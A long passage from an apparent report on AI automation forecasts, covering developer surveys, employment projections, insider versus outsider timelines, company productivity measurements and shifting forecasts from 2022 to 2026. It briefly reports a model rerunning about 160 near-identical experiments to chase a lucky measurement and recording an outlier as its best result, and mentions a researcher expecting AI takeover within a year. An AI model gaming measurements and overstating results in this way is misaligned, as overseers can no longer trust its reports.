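Developers can also feel threatened by an employer's enthusiasm for AI, regardless of what AI can do. Cawley (2026), in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, reports that most developers fear losing their job if they don't use AI. If a manager replaces a developer who refuses to use AI with someone who will, the developer loses their job even though AI hasn't automated it.

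Ordinary job losses make the answers even harder to interpret. Comeau (2025) discusses a developer survey in which about 8% of respondents said they had been laid off in the past year. If every developer faced that risk each year, about a third would be laid off at least once in five years. Some would blame AI even if the real cause was a recession or a failed product, and would presumably describe AI as a threat in later surveys.

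AI Impacts told the AI researchers in its survey to ignore adoption, so they forecast only what AI will be able to do. Whether developers feel threatened also depends on their employer, their savings and how easily they could find other work. A researcher with a permanent university post could expect AI to match them by 2035 and still feel secure. The low share of developers who feel threatened is therefore not evidence for or against the late dates that AI researchers gave for the automation of their own job.

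### Do developers expect AI to replace other people first?

AI researchers expected machines to master truck driving, retail sales and surgery before AI research. Developers may similarly see their own jobs as safer than other people's. The clearest test would be to ask each developer for the same forecast, with the same deadline, about their own job, a colleague's job and a different occupation. These polls didn't do that, so the evidence is indirect.

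In the 2024 survey, Stack Overflow also asked which ethical issues about AI mattered most to respondents, who could choose any number. About 34% chose AI replacing jobs, while 12% thought AI threatened their own jobs. Among people learning to code, the figures were 41% and 15%. But someone can consider job losses an important ethical issue without expecting many of them.

In a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, 64% felt that AI had made them more productive, but job displacement topped their list of AI risks, according to CyberMaterial. The organisers warned that developers who already use and care about AI were probably more likely to take part, according to beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*. Lenny's Newsletter found that even tech workers who were optimistic about their own career might not recommend it to their friends.

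These results fit the idea that developers think AI will affect others more than themselves, but they don't show that developers are fooling themselves. If AI were going to eliminate one in ten developers' jobs, and every developer knew this, all of them could correctly say that AI threatens developers' jobs but probably won't take their own. Established developers may also be right to recommend a different career to a friend. If companies respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, established developers could keep their jobs while the friend struggles to get one.

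The polls also miss many people who have already lost their jobs. Our World in Data notes that people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see its survey. Someone who has left programming has little reason to visit the site, so if many developers lost their jobs, the remaining respondents could be people who feel relatively safe.

### Forecasts of employment

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that from 2024 to 2034 the number of software developers, testers and quality assurance analysts would grow by 15%, while the number of computer programmers would fall by 6%. The Bureau classifies programmers as a separate, much smaller group whose work is more narrowly focused on writing and testing code. The two projections would be consistent with employers needing fewer people just to write code but more people to decide what software should do and make sure it works.

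Metaculus forecasters are much more pessimistic than the Bureau about developers, with a median forecast of a 10% fall in employment between 2025 and 2035. The periods differ by a year and the Bureau's group includes testers, but neither difference could plausibly explain a gap of 25 percentage points. The forecasters had the advantage of seeing how AI coding agents developed in 2026, after the Bureau made its projections. But they were a small group and disagreed widely.

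In late 2025, LEAP's panel forecast the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who would have at most a year's experience. That share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, but had fallen to about 7% by the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040, ending at 7.8%. The median superforecaster expected a partial recovery to 10%.

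If a company hires 10,000 people a year, a fall in the share of beginners from 15% to 7% means it hires 700 beginners instead of 1,500. One panelist expected companies to combine contractors with AI tools and hire mostly mid-level staff themselves. Others thought the wider economy would influence the share more than AI would. The timing fits either explanation. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and the share was still the same in 2023 as in 2019, but companies may have needed a year or two to learn what the tools could do.

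The forecast covers all new employees, not just programmers. It also predicts the share of new hires who are beginners, which can stay at 7% even if the number of jobs falls sharply. If the same company cut its hiring to 1,000 people a year, 70 beginners would still make up 7% of its hires.

The median forecast stays at 7% for 15 years, whereas the share should fall towards zero if AI were about to make beginners useless. The median expert therefore seems to have expected large companies to keep some entry-level jobs throughout the 2030s. Companies also need beginners if they want experienced staff later, unless smaller employers train them or AI reduces the need for experienced staff as well. But the same panel underestimated AI's progress on hard programming problems and may have made the same mistake in its hiring forecast.

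### How jobs could grow while AI writes the code

When AI reduces the human hours needed to produce software, developers keep their jobs only if customers want proportionally more software. If AI removed 90% of the hours, customers would have to want ten times as much.

Coding is only part of a developer's work. If developers spend half their hours on it and AI takes over 90% of that, each piece of software needs 55% of the human hours it used to need. Customers would then have to want about 1.8 times as much software to keep every developer employed, far less than the tenfold increase that "AI writes 90% of the code" might suggest.

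Whether customers want that much more software depends on how far the price falls. If developers' pay were the only cost, the price would fall to 55% of its old level, and customers could buy 1.8 times as much software for the same money. Employment would grow if they spent more on software than before, and shrink if they spent less.

Software companies also pay for computers, offices, sales staff and AI itself. If developers' pay was originally 70% of the total cost, reducing it to 55% of its former level brings it to 38.5% of the old total. Adding the other 30% and, say, 5% for AI brings the new cost to 73.5% of the old one. The price falls by only about a quarter, but customers must still buy 1.8 times as much software to keep employment steady, which means spending a third more in total.

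Customers could well buy much more software as it gets cheaper if a lot of useful software was previously too expensive to write. A small bakery might never have paid a developer to build a program that predicts how much bread it will sell, but might do so at a lower price. Demand would grow much less for something like a payroll system, since a company that already has a good one doesn't need a second. Growth also takes time, because customers have to notice that software has become cheaper and think of uses for it. If AI improves faster than demand grows, developers could lose jobs for several years, even if demand eventually catches up.

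This kind of growth depends on there still being work for people to do. In the example, developers spend most of their remaining hours on work other than coding, such as talking to customers and checking results. If AI takes over that work too, and does it more cheaply, extra demand for software creates no more work for people because AI does it all. Some jobs might survive because customers want, or the law requires, a person to take responsibility, but rising software sales would no longer create many new jobs.

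Growing employment is therefore poor evidence that AI is far from being able to do a developer's job. The number of developers could rise for years while AI does more and more of the work, then fall quickly once AI can do the rest. Falling employment doesn't prove that AI can do the job either. In the example, employment shrinks if spending on software grows by less than a third, even though people still do over half the work.

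## Why do people inside AI companies expect automation sooner?

People at companies that develop leading AI models seem to expect automation decades sooner than other researchers do, mostly because the comparison is between what company leaders say in public and what everyone else says in surveys. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while ESPAI's respondents gave 2053 or later as the date by which their own job had a 50% chance of being automated. When ordinary industry staff and outside experts answer the same questions, their answers barely differ, though few of the staff surveyed so far worked at the leading companies.

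### What company leaders say

OpenAI repeated its 2028 date for an automated researcher in September 2026, when it announced that it had met its earlier target of a "research intern". It describes the automated researcher as a system that works "under human supervision" to improve AI models and make them safer. The date is a target, and a company can set a target it expects to miss.

Other statements are about milestones that have supposedly been reached already. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month, company president Greg Brockman said that artificial general intelligence was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, claimed only that the model was the research intern he had wanted.

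Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years (cited in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). For that to happen, AI would have to be able to do the work, and employers would have to replace people with it very quickly.

Anthropic was more cautious about research in June 2026. It described three possible futures: AI progress stalls, people keep directing ever more productive AI, or AI builds its own successors. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered a stall unlikely and saw itself on the second path.

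| Who | When they said it | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | AI does AI research under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| Amodei | 2025 | Unemployment reaches 10–20% | Within five years (possible) |
| Metaculus forecasters | Autumn 2025 | OpenAI reports that AI can fully automate AI research | September 2031 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in every kind of desk job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
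| ESPAI respondents | October 2023 | Machines could do an AI researcher's job better and more cheaply | Between 2053 and 2116 |

People don't have to work at an AI company to expect automation soon. Outsiders who follow AI forecasting closely give dates much nearer to OpenAI's than to those of ESPAI's conference authors. The Metaculus date is only three and a half years after OpenAI's target, and it is for a harder achievement. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives its author's median estimate as about five years until AI matches people at AI research.

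### The same questions for staff and outsiders

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The first three counts include only people who qualified after a check. The survey took about eight hours on average.

Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios very similar to LEAP's. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

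The study reports company staff and policy researchers together, as "AI experts". The middle half of this group gave the rapid scenario a 5% to 20% chance, compared with 7% to 20% among economists. At most a quarter of the AI experts, or 13 people, therefore gave it more than 20%. Even if all 13 worked at AI companies, more than half of the company staff gave it 20% or less.

These people gave their answers to researchers rather than to their employer or the press, and what they said differs from what their industry's leaders say. But the scenario, like LEAP's, also covers robots, so someone who was sure that AI would take over AI research by 2029 could still consider the scenario unlikely.

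The AI experts differed more from economists about the effects of rapid AI progress. With rapid progress, they expected the US economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while economists expected 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth and employment came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from views of how fast AI would improve.

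LEAP's results suggest the same, since its industry members' forecasts hardly differed from those of its other experts. Murphy and colleagues also noted that the panel as a whole expected slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies had predicted.

Neither study reached many people at those companies. Only 8% of LEAP's participants worked at the top laboratories. Karger and colleagues invited research and engineering staff from companies that develop or apply leading models, including well-funded start-ups, and about 3% of all the experts they contacted completed the survey. The invited staff could include engineers at start-ups that pay to use another company's model, who work in the AI industry but have never seen an unreleased model.

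### Laboratory and university researchers

The interviews by Field and colleagues come closest to directly comparing the leading companies with universities. Their 25 participants included seven researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, four who had left such a company, and nine academics. The interviewers asked whether there was a clear path to AI that automates AI research or whether large obstacles remained.

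Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research. Academics were more divided, and several named major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will do so. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

Company researchers tended to reason from coding to research. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. They suggested using METR's time horizons to put automation "on a calendar", and thought that AI would be able to do 40-hour tasks after about five more doublings. That would happen in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months from September 2025, or in summer 2028 if it doubled every seven months. OpenAI's target falls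 between those dates. Anyone can do this calculation with published figures, so the disagreement is mostly about whether an AI that can complete 40-hour coding tasks can also do research.

The participants offered several explanations for the divide:

- People at the companies had watched AI improve from the inside, and had seen earlier arguments for scepticism turn out to be false.
- "Deep believers" in AI often leave universities to join the companies.
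- Companies answer to investors, which encourages them to exaggerate.
- Academics gain respect by criticising, and risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they talk about runaway AI progress.

Academic culture can't be the main reason ESPAI respondents gave such late dates. The survey publishes answers anonymously, so nobody risked their reputation by writing "10 years".

Twenty-five people are far too few to measure the size of the divide. They were also an unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, recruited ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and chose seven because they had published on related subjects. An AI model sorted the participants' views into categories for the charts that compare groups. The interviews covered obstacles to automating research and didn't produce a set of dates.

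### Could Claude replace a junior colleague?

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes an early 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked some of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model at the time, could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Of the 16 respondents, five first gave an answer other than "unlikely". When Anthropic followed up, four of the five agreed that it was unlikely and one never answered the question directly.

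METR found serious problems with this survey. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so people had to give the same answer whether they saw a 1% or a 49% chance. Staff were told on the form that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was introduced with a phrase about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form.

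Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it didn't. In their first answers, about the same share of people took early replacement seriously as with the earlier model, although Mythos Preview was more capable.

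Staff said that Mythos Preview was worse than a junior colleague at managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded an outlier as a new best result.

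These surveys provide little evidence about whether insiders expect automation sooner than outsiders. An insider who expects AI to replace junior researchers in 2028 and one who expects it in 2060 would both answer "unlikely within three months". The respondents who gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of replacing junior researchers clearly expected this much earlier than ESPAI's participants did, but they were a minority of a very small group.

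The answers weren't anonymous either, at least in the survey on Opus 4.6, because Anthropic knew whom to contact. The most useful evidence would be anonymous forecasts from staff at the leading companies of when AI research will be automated, but none of the surveys and interviews described here provides them.

### Unreleased models and daily use

If insiders expect automation sooner because they see models before the public does, staff who have access to those models should give earlier dates than outsiders when they answer anonymously. Staff without access, including most people at start-ups, should answer as outsiders do. The gap between insiders and outsiders should shrink whenever a company releases its latest model.

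LEAP and Karger and colleagues' study found no gap, which is compatible with this explanation, since most of the industry staff in both probably had no special access. But a head start of a few months can't explain a difference of decades. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a company six months ahead of the public would have a model that could handle tasks 2.8 times as long, but outsiders who know the trend can allow for that advantage in their forecasts.

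Access could matter more if insiders learned something that the trend doesn't show, such as how much AI speeds up their own research. In its description of Mythos Preview, which it hadn't released, Anthropic said staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. A writer at Redwood Research wrote that believing this figure would cut the expected wait for AI that can take over coding from four years to 1.3, and for AI that matches people at AI research from five years to 2.5.

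The author didn't believe that staff were four times as productive with AI, and guessed that the true speed-up was about 1.55-fold. "Four times as productive" can mean several things. Staff might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of that work was only worth doing because AI made it quick. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of tasks in its coding tool were minor fixes of a kind that people said they would normally put off. A company would gain far more than this if all its staff could think, write and hold meetings four times as fast.

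Even a fourfold speed-up of labour wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. The author assumes that progress in AI methods is proportional to the speed of labour raised to the power 0.55, so methods would improve about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). If two thirds of all AI progress comes from better methods and the rest from larger training runs, overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. With the author's guess of a 1.55-fold speed-up of labour, the same formula gives about 1.2 times. Insiders who take the figure of four at face value would therefore have a very different idea of how close automation is.

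Staff may also expect early automation because they use coding agents all day. In that case, heavier users should predict earlier automation in anonymous surveys, wherever they work. For example, Latent Space's writers, who are outside the companies, had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used it heavily on practical tasks, and concluded that it belonged to a new class of fully capable AI engineers. However, they write for people who build products with AI, so they were not very sceptical to begin with.

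The large surveys may have come too early to detect this effect. Karger and colleagues finished theirs in February 2026. OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of that year, but by mid-August was using them every day, enough to cost an outside customer more than $600 a day.

Daily use also exposes people to AI's mistakes, as the complaints about Mythos Preview show. Heavy use gives insiders more evidence than outsiders have, but their impressions of how much AI helps them may be less reliable than they think. METR is sceptical of such estimates because of its own randomised trials on developers' productivity, and it doubts even more that staff can judge what a new model could do with better tools.

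### Money, belief and definitions

AI companies need investors, and a company that says it will soon automate research sounds more valuable than one that expects to need researchers until the 2050s. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. If this is why insiders predict early dates, the dates they give anonymously should be later than the ones they give in public.

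The evidence fits this quite well, since leaders predict upheaval within a few years while most industry staff consider rapid progress by 2030 unlikely. But the leaders may be sincere and more optimistic than their employees, as people who start companies often are. Anonymity may not remove the incentive, because staff who own shares have reason to hope their company will succeed, and hope can affect what people honestly believe.

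Companies also have reasons to play down what their models can do. Anthropic has to take stricter precautions if a model can replace its researchers, so low answers in its staff surveys were more convenient for the company than high ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. OpenAI likewise warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures on agent use. Neither statement looks like an attempt to impress investors regardless of the facts.

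People may join AI companies because they already expect powerful AI soon. If this self-selection explains their earlier forecasts, staff should give early dates even when they answer anonymously, whether or not they have access to the best models, and they should still do so after leaving. Early dates should also be most common at the companies that talk most about automating research.

The four former company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views about whether the path to automation was clear. If self-selection alone explained the earlier forecasts inside companies, we would expect these four to agree with their old colleagues. However, sceptics may be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to draw a conclusion from. Industry staff and economists gave similar forecasts, which is also evidence against strong self-selection in the industry as a whole,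 though not at the few companies that set out to build general AI. Asking researchers for dates before they join a company, and again a year later, would separate the views they already held from what they learned there.

Finally, insiders and outsiders may be predicting different events. If that explained the whole gap, company staff answering anonymously would agree with outsiders whenever both groups answered the same precise question. LEAP and Karger et al. found that the two groups roughly agreed. Their scenarios are broad, but everyone received the same description of what AI would be able to do.

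The definitions certainly differ a lot. OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, so people could still choose the problems and judge the results. ESPAI's question was about machines that do the entire job unaided, better and more cheaply than people. Anthropic's risk threshold is closer to ESPAI's definition, because one way to reach it is for AI to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic applied this standard in April 2026 and concluded that Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

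Definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. ESPAI's respondents didn't expect AI to turn a one-sentence question into a publishable machine-learning paper until 2042, and that is an arguably easier task than what OpenAI hopes to achieve by 2028. Some of the 14-year difference must come from real disagreement, or from ESPAI's respondents having answered in 2023, before they could have seen today's agents.

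Incentives and definitions best fit the available answers, because they explain why company leaders expect automation sooner than other experts do, while industry staff give forecasts similar to those of other experts. Access, daily use and self-selection could still be important at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where their effects should be strongest and where the surveys have reached the fewest people.

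### Company figures and Epoch AI's test

Companies have begun to publish measurements that could show whether their staff have good reason to expect early automation. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure is weaker evidence about research than it seems, because The Decoder reports that human review of the code had become the new bottleneck. If a company writes code ten times as fast but reviews it at the old speed, it can't use most of the extra code.

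Anthropic has also estimated AI's share of the whole research process. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it wants to show the public how much of AI development AI performs. The main result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026), is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

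*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude led was under 1% in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but fully autonomous in none of it.

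If people no longer spent any time on the 26% that Claude leads, and AI saved no time on anything else, they would need 74% of their former hours for the same output and be about 1.35 times as productive. The real figure could be higher, because AI also helps with other tasks, or lower, because supervision takes time. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

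Epoch AI tested models on its own work and got a much less favorable result. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" do the staff's jobs. Six models had attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models met about 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Hong repeated the test with newer models in November, and again none met the standard for employees.

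These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Epoch AI asked whether a model's work was as good as an employee's, while Anthropic asked who did most of the work. A person may have corrected Claude several times on a task that Claude led. The tasks also differ, because much of Anthropic's work is programming. A model can test code by running it, but it can't test a research article or a graphic that way.

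Epoch AI's result deserves more weight than Anthropic's on whether AI can replace a researcher. People graded the work by hand, against a standard they already used, and Epoch AI doesn't sell the models. Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's role, based on records that outsiders can't inspect. Hong found that models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. That is a reason for caution about Claude's ratings, although rating who did a task is different from rating how well it was done. Epoch AI's test, however, covers only 11 tasks at one small organisation that studies AI and doesn't build leading models.

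Anthropic's figures are more useful for judging how much AI contributes when people supervise it. Claude's ratings may be too generous, but if the rating method stayed the same, that alone would hardly explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Insiders therefore have good evidence that AI will do most of the research under supervision within a few years, but much weaker evidence that it will soon do the research without people.

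Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this, because Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access to its internal data. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, nearly all the evidence on automated AI research at the start of 2026 came from patchy information that companies had chosen to release.

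The people who ran Epoch AI's tests don't necessarily expect automation to come late. Before the larger test, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of the job to AI, which failed every task. Ho still expected that to change by the end of the decade.

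## How did the forecasts move after 2022?

Forecasts of highly capable AI moved earlier after 2022, but not steadily. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers moved their date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after hardly changing it in the previous six years. Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI about ten years earlier, then pushed it back by three and a half years during 2025. In November 2026, a small group of specialists concluded that AI would probably be able to replace AI researchers in 2027. A few months earlier, the most optimistic of them had given a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028.

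### Dates and waits

In 2022, the researchers forecast HLMI for 2060, 38 years away. In 2023, they forecast it for 2047, 24 years away. If the year had brought no surprises, the date should have stayed at about 2060, and the wait should have fallen only to 37 years. One year of the 14-year drop in the wait was the passage of time, and the other 13 came from a change of opinion or of respondents.

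If the wait had stayed at 38 years, the date would have slipped by a year for every year that passed, to 2061. A forecast that slips like this can still be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks HLMI depends on one breakthrough, which has a 5% chance of happening in any year. Until the breakthrough comes, they would be right to keep saying "13 or 14 years", because that is always how long it takes for the chance to reach 50%. People who think progress builds up gradually should keep their date much steadier, though it should still slip a little, because each year without HLMI rules out some of the early dates they had considered possible.

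| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Wait in years | 50% date for FAOL | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The table subtracts the survey year from the forecast date, so its waits can differ by a year from the published ones. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the wait for HLMI fell by seven years, but six years had passed, so opinion had barely changed. The change can sound larger when measured by the wait instead of the date. In announcing the preliminary 2022 result, Grace described the forecast as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. The date had moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059, and the final analysis reduced that to one.

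The forecast date for FAOL was much less stable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Few people answered the question in either of the first two rounds, so the 2022 date may have been unusually late by chance, and the 48-year fall probably exaggerates how far opinion moved. The 2023 date is 20 years earlier than the 2016 date.

### Before ChatGPT

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues again questioned 49 researchers from the 2016 survey. The group's combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, and the wait had grown from 46 years to 57. The change wasn't statistically significant and could easily be due to chance in such a small group, but it was in the opposite direction from the later fall in forecasts.

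The new respondents to the 2019 survey expected some individual milestones much sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, they forecast that AI would write a bestselling novel in 2034, while the 2016 respondents had forecast 2059. However, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), many questions were reworded for the 2019 survey, so much of it isn't directly comparable with the other rounds.

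ESPAI's task forecasts mostly moved in the opposite direction. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Some of the later dates were unavoidable because the survey asked only about the future, so respondents in 2022 couldn't repeat a 2016 forecast that AI would master a task by 2021.

### The fall between 2022 and 2023

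The forecast dates for HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052) both moved earlier by a statistically significant amount, and the date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier. The early end of the HLMI forecast moved much less than the middle. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance went from 2029 to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones. On average, the dates moved one year earlier. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but respondents expected AI to master most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move earlier. The second round came about 14 months after the first, so the average wait for a task shrank by a little over two years. If a typical task was eight years away in 2022, its wait shrank by more than a quarter, compared with 37% for HLMI.

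Respondents expected HLMI sooner than before, but their views on what would follow it stayed the same. In both years, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. The median answer to the argument that AI could make progress more than ten times faster was still "even chance."

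AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since presented the results of the 2024 round. Its subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecasts moved earlier again, but not by how much.

### Could different respondents explain the fall?

Grace and colleagues found that authors from the venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the original conferences, so the added venues probably do not explain why the expected date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. If half of the respondents came from the original conferences and still expected HLMI in 2060, the other half would have had to expect it around 2034 to bring the combined date to 2047. A 26-year gap between the two groups would have been obvious.

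A change in where respondents came from wouldn't explain the whole shift either. People who took their first degree in Asia gave earlier dates than the rest, but even going from no such respondents to only such respondents would have moved the date by roughly 11 years, less than the 13 it moved.

Changes in wording are also an unlikely cause, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical from round to round. It made only minor edits to some task descriptions and added new questions.

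These checks can't rule out a change in who was publishing at the same conferences. Machine learning was attracting a lot of new people, and someone who entered the field because of ChatGPT may expect faster progress than someone who joined ten years earlier. Enthusiasts may also have become more willing to answer surveys. But these groups would have to differ enormously from their colleagues to explain the whole fall, so most of it was probably a real change of opinion. Surveying the 2022 respondents again would have shown whether they had changed their minds. The 2019 survey did this on a small scale with earlier respondents.

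### Metaculus from 2022 to 2026

Forecasts on Metaculus' question about the first general AI system have moved in ways that an occasional survey would miss. The median was 2040 at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI listed it as 2039 in a comparison of forecasts made in 2023.

Other experienced forecasters held views similar to Metaculus's at the time. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records, published its members' forecasts for artificial general intelligence in January 2023. On average, they gave a 31% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2041. Both groups expected it about 20 years earlier than the researchers in the 2022 ESPAI did.

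| Date of reading | Metaculus median | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | About 18 |
| 2023 | 2039 | About 16 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.2 |
| October 2025 | Autumn 2033 | About 8 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 |

Metaculus' median forecast of the wait until general AI fell by more than 12 years in the 28 months to February 2025, over five times the time that had passed. The wait then grew by almost three years in eight months. By 26 February 2026, the forecast date had started moving earlier again, but only slowly. In June 2026, the median wait was still longer than it had been in February 2025.

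Some of this movement may come from new users. A few hundred people joined the question between February 2025 and June 2026. If their views differed, they could have shifted the median without any earlier forecaster changing their mind.

Because of the model-car test, a forecaster can also be very impressed by AI's coding and still see little reason to change their date. In February 2026, the question's page listed other factors that could affect the date. These included reliable AI agents that can carry out more than 50 steps, as well as a collapse in funding for AI companies and a war over Taiwan, neither of which depends on how well the latest model performs.

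### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Well-known individual forecasters followed much the same path. FutureSearch charted the forecasts of 13 people, along with its own and those of Metaculus, from 2023 to April 2026. Most had moved their forecasts earlier by the start of 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

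The chart groups forecasts into four dates, so it labels some changes from January 2026 "late 2025". FutureSearch chose people who had published at least two precise forecasts. Such people follow AI unusually closely and often read the same news and each other's work, so their shifts in the same direction in early 2026 are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen independent ones.

A forum version of the article, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), links each shift in forecasts to the companies that stood out at the time. In its account, in 2023 and 2024 people moved their forecasts earlier in response to OpenAI and ChatGPT. In 2025, when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were prominent, they moved them later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again because of Anthropic's rapid progress. This summary is plausible, but it doesn't record each forecaster's reasons.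 It fits the results from 2025, when AI fell short of some of the fastest forecasts, such as the SWE-bench score predicted in *AI 2027*.

The sharpest recent change was in forecasts about AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. On 16 August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and the other forecasters were less optimistic. On 10 November, all of them said it would probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI progress by much.

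Their reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

That depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold. Raising the twofold estimate to the power 0.8 gives the figure of 1.7, and the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's range. At the lower end, AI would be useful to researchers but would hardly transform their work. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main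 conclusion.

Others changed their forecasts after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several reactions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports that many people were sceptical. The collection can't show what share of informed people changed their forecasts, because people whose forecasts stay the same have much less reason to announce it.

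### The same panelists nine months apart

LEAP provides better evidence of how a broad group's views changed, because it can compare the same people's answers over time. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked panelists to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

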